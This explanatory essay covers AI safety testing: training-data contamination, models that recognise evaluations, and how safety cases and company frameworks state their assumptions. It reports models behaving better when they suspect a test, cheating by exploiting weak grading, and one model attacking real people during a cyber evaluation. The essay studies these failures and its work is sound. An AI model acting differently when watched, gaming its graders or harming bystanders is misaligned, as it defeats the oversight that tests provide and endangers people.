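If developers can't infer a model's behaviour from its data, they have to rely more on tests. But a test predicts how the model will behave in use only if the test questions were not in its training data. Borg and colleagues used different human figures in each of SMIRK's datasets for this reason. This separation is hard to maintain with text from the internet, because people publish test questions, discuss them in forums and copy the answers into other pages.

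Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 300 of them appeared in the training text with their answers, and the model has memorised those. (The figures are illustrative.) If it can answer 60% of new questions, its score will be

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

A safety test can mislead in the same way. A model may refuse the dangerous requests in a published test because its training data included those exact requests with refusals, and still comply with an unpublished dangerous request.

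Developers can search their training text for the test questions and remove exact copies. Translations and paraphrases are harder to find, and outsiders can't search if the data are secret. A better check is to write new questions of equal difficulty after the training text has been collected, and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. In the example, the drop from 72% to 60% would reveal the problem. Like a detector's verification data, the new questions are useful only while they stay private.

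### Models that recognise tests

New test questions do not help if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This resembles the chest X-ray networks that identified the hospital an image came from. The feature "this looks like a test" is present in the tests and mostly absent in use, so a model whose good behaviour depends on it can pass any number of tests and still behave badly in use.

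The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. In December 2026, alongside *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it published findings on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

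A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may decide that it is and behave no differently. In the worst case, though, tests could greatly understate the failure rate. For example, a model might behave badly in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases and never in actual use, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.04%, which is 1/25 of the rate in actual use. A run of 1,000 tests would have about a two-thirds chance of showing no failures, whereas 1,000 real cases would produce about ten.

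To find the real effect, testers have to vary the model's belief that it is in a test while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this on a small scale for two other Anthropic models. The task offered an obvious way to cheat, and one version of the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Adding that sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

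The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On peralice's collection of cheating tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But from other tasks, peralice had the impression that Fable 5.2 exploited weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. If the result holds up, these tests may have partly measured how well each model recognises an obvious trap.

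Anthropic has also tried to measure when recognising a test affects a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal values as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and acted differently in some way as a result. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. This measure is stricter than AISI's, which may be why the number is lower. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other test results for the effect.

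Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a false belief that it was in a test cannot fully explain what it did.

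Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. It still counts against the model because the model may make the same mistake in real use, whereas good behaviour counts for less when the model may have recognised the test.

### How safety cases for these models state their assumptions

A safety case could list all of these conditions. Many AI companies already publish safety frameworks, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a framework is a policy for the whole company, whereas a safety case assesses one system. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) The paper proposes that companies use safety cases to show how they have followed their frameworks.

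An argument that a language model is safe often takes one of two forms. One is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, which assumes that testing revealed everything it can do. The other is that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, which assumes that it will behave in use as it did in tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out an argument of this kind as numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across many situations, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the actual training processes, and an assessment of the models themselves. None of the four gives a rating stronger than "unlikely", so the overall claim is stronger than any of them. This is reasonable if the four are separate lines of evidence, but less so if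 they share a weakness. A model's ability to recognise tests could weaken both the assessment and the experience with earlier models, and the report lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", closely resembles the unsupported assumption about credible hazards in the standard on safety case diagrams. But Anthropic presents it as a claim to argue for, so a reviewer can dispute it.

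Company frameworks are much less explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. One criterion is whether a company clearly outlines the assumptions behind its assurance processes, which are the methods it would use to show that an advanced model is safe from loss of control.

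| Score for stating assumptions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Meta |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Google DeepMind earned its score by acknowledging that such processes need assumptions, such as how a model tends to behave, but it did not list the assumptions for any particular process. Meta recognised that deception could make test results unreliable. No company scored above 10% on the related criterion of committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

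The overall scores barely reflect how well companies state their assumptions, because that criterion carries only 0.75% of the total weight. Stelling and colleagues judged only the frameworks, so they would have missed any assumptions a company wrote down elsewhere. Some of the documents have changed since the assessment. Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, and OpenAI has published an additional one that explains how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union.

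The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a model is safe because its developers could not find a problem when they tested it for release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one step in confirming those decisions. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training and to cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data.

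They also criticise a published template for resting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reviewer would look for assumptions in that missing argument. Test results support the claim only if the tests brought out the model's full ability and covered the attacks that matter.

The comparison with engines is imperfect because an engineer can calculate much of what will follow from thickening a fan blade, while a developer may not be able to do the same for a fine-tuning dataset, as the number lists and the insecure code show. Records of design decisions are therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine. But the same experiments suggest that testing at release is weaker too, since a tester who knows nothing about the training may use the wrong prompt or ask about the wrong subject. Development records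 would at least help testers choose what to test.

OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results.) It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases together with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. By starting during training, OpenAI can record facts that nobody can reconstruct later from the data alone, such as which model generated a list of numbers and what instructions it had.
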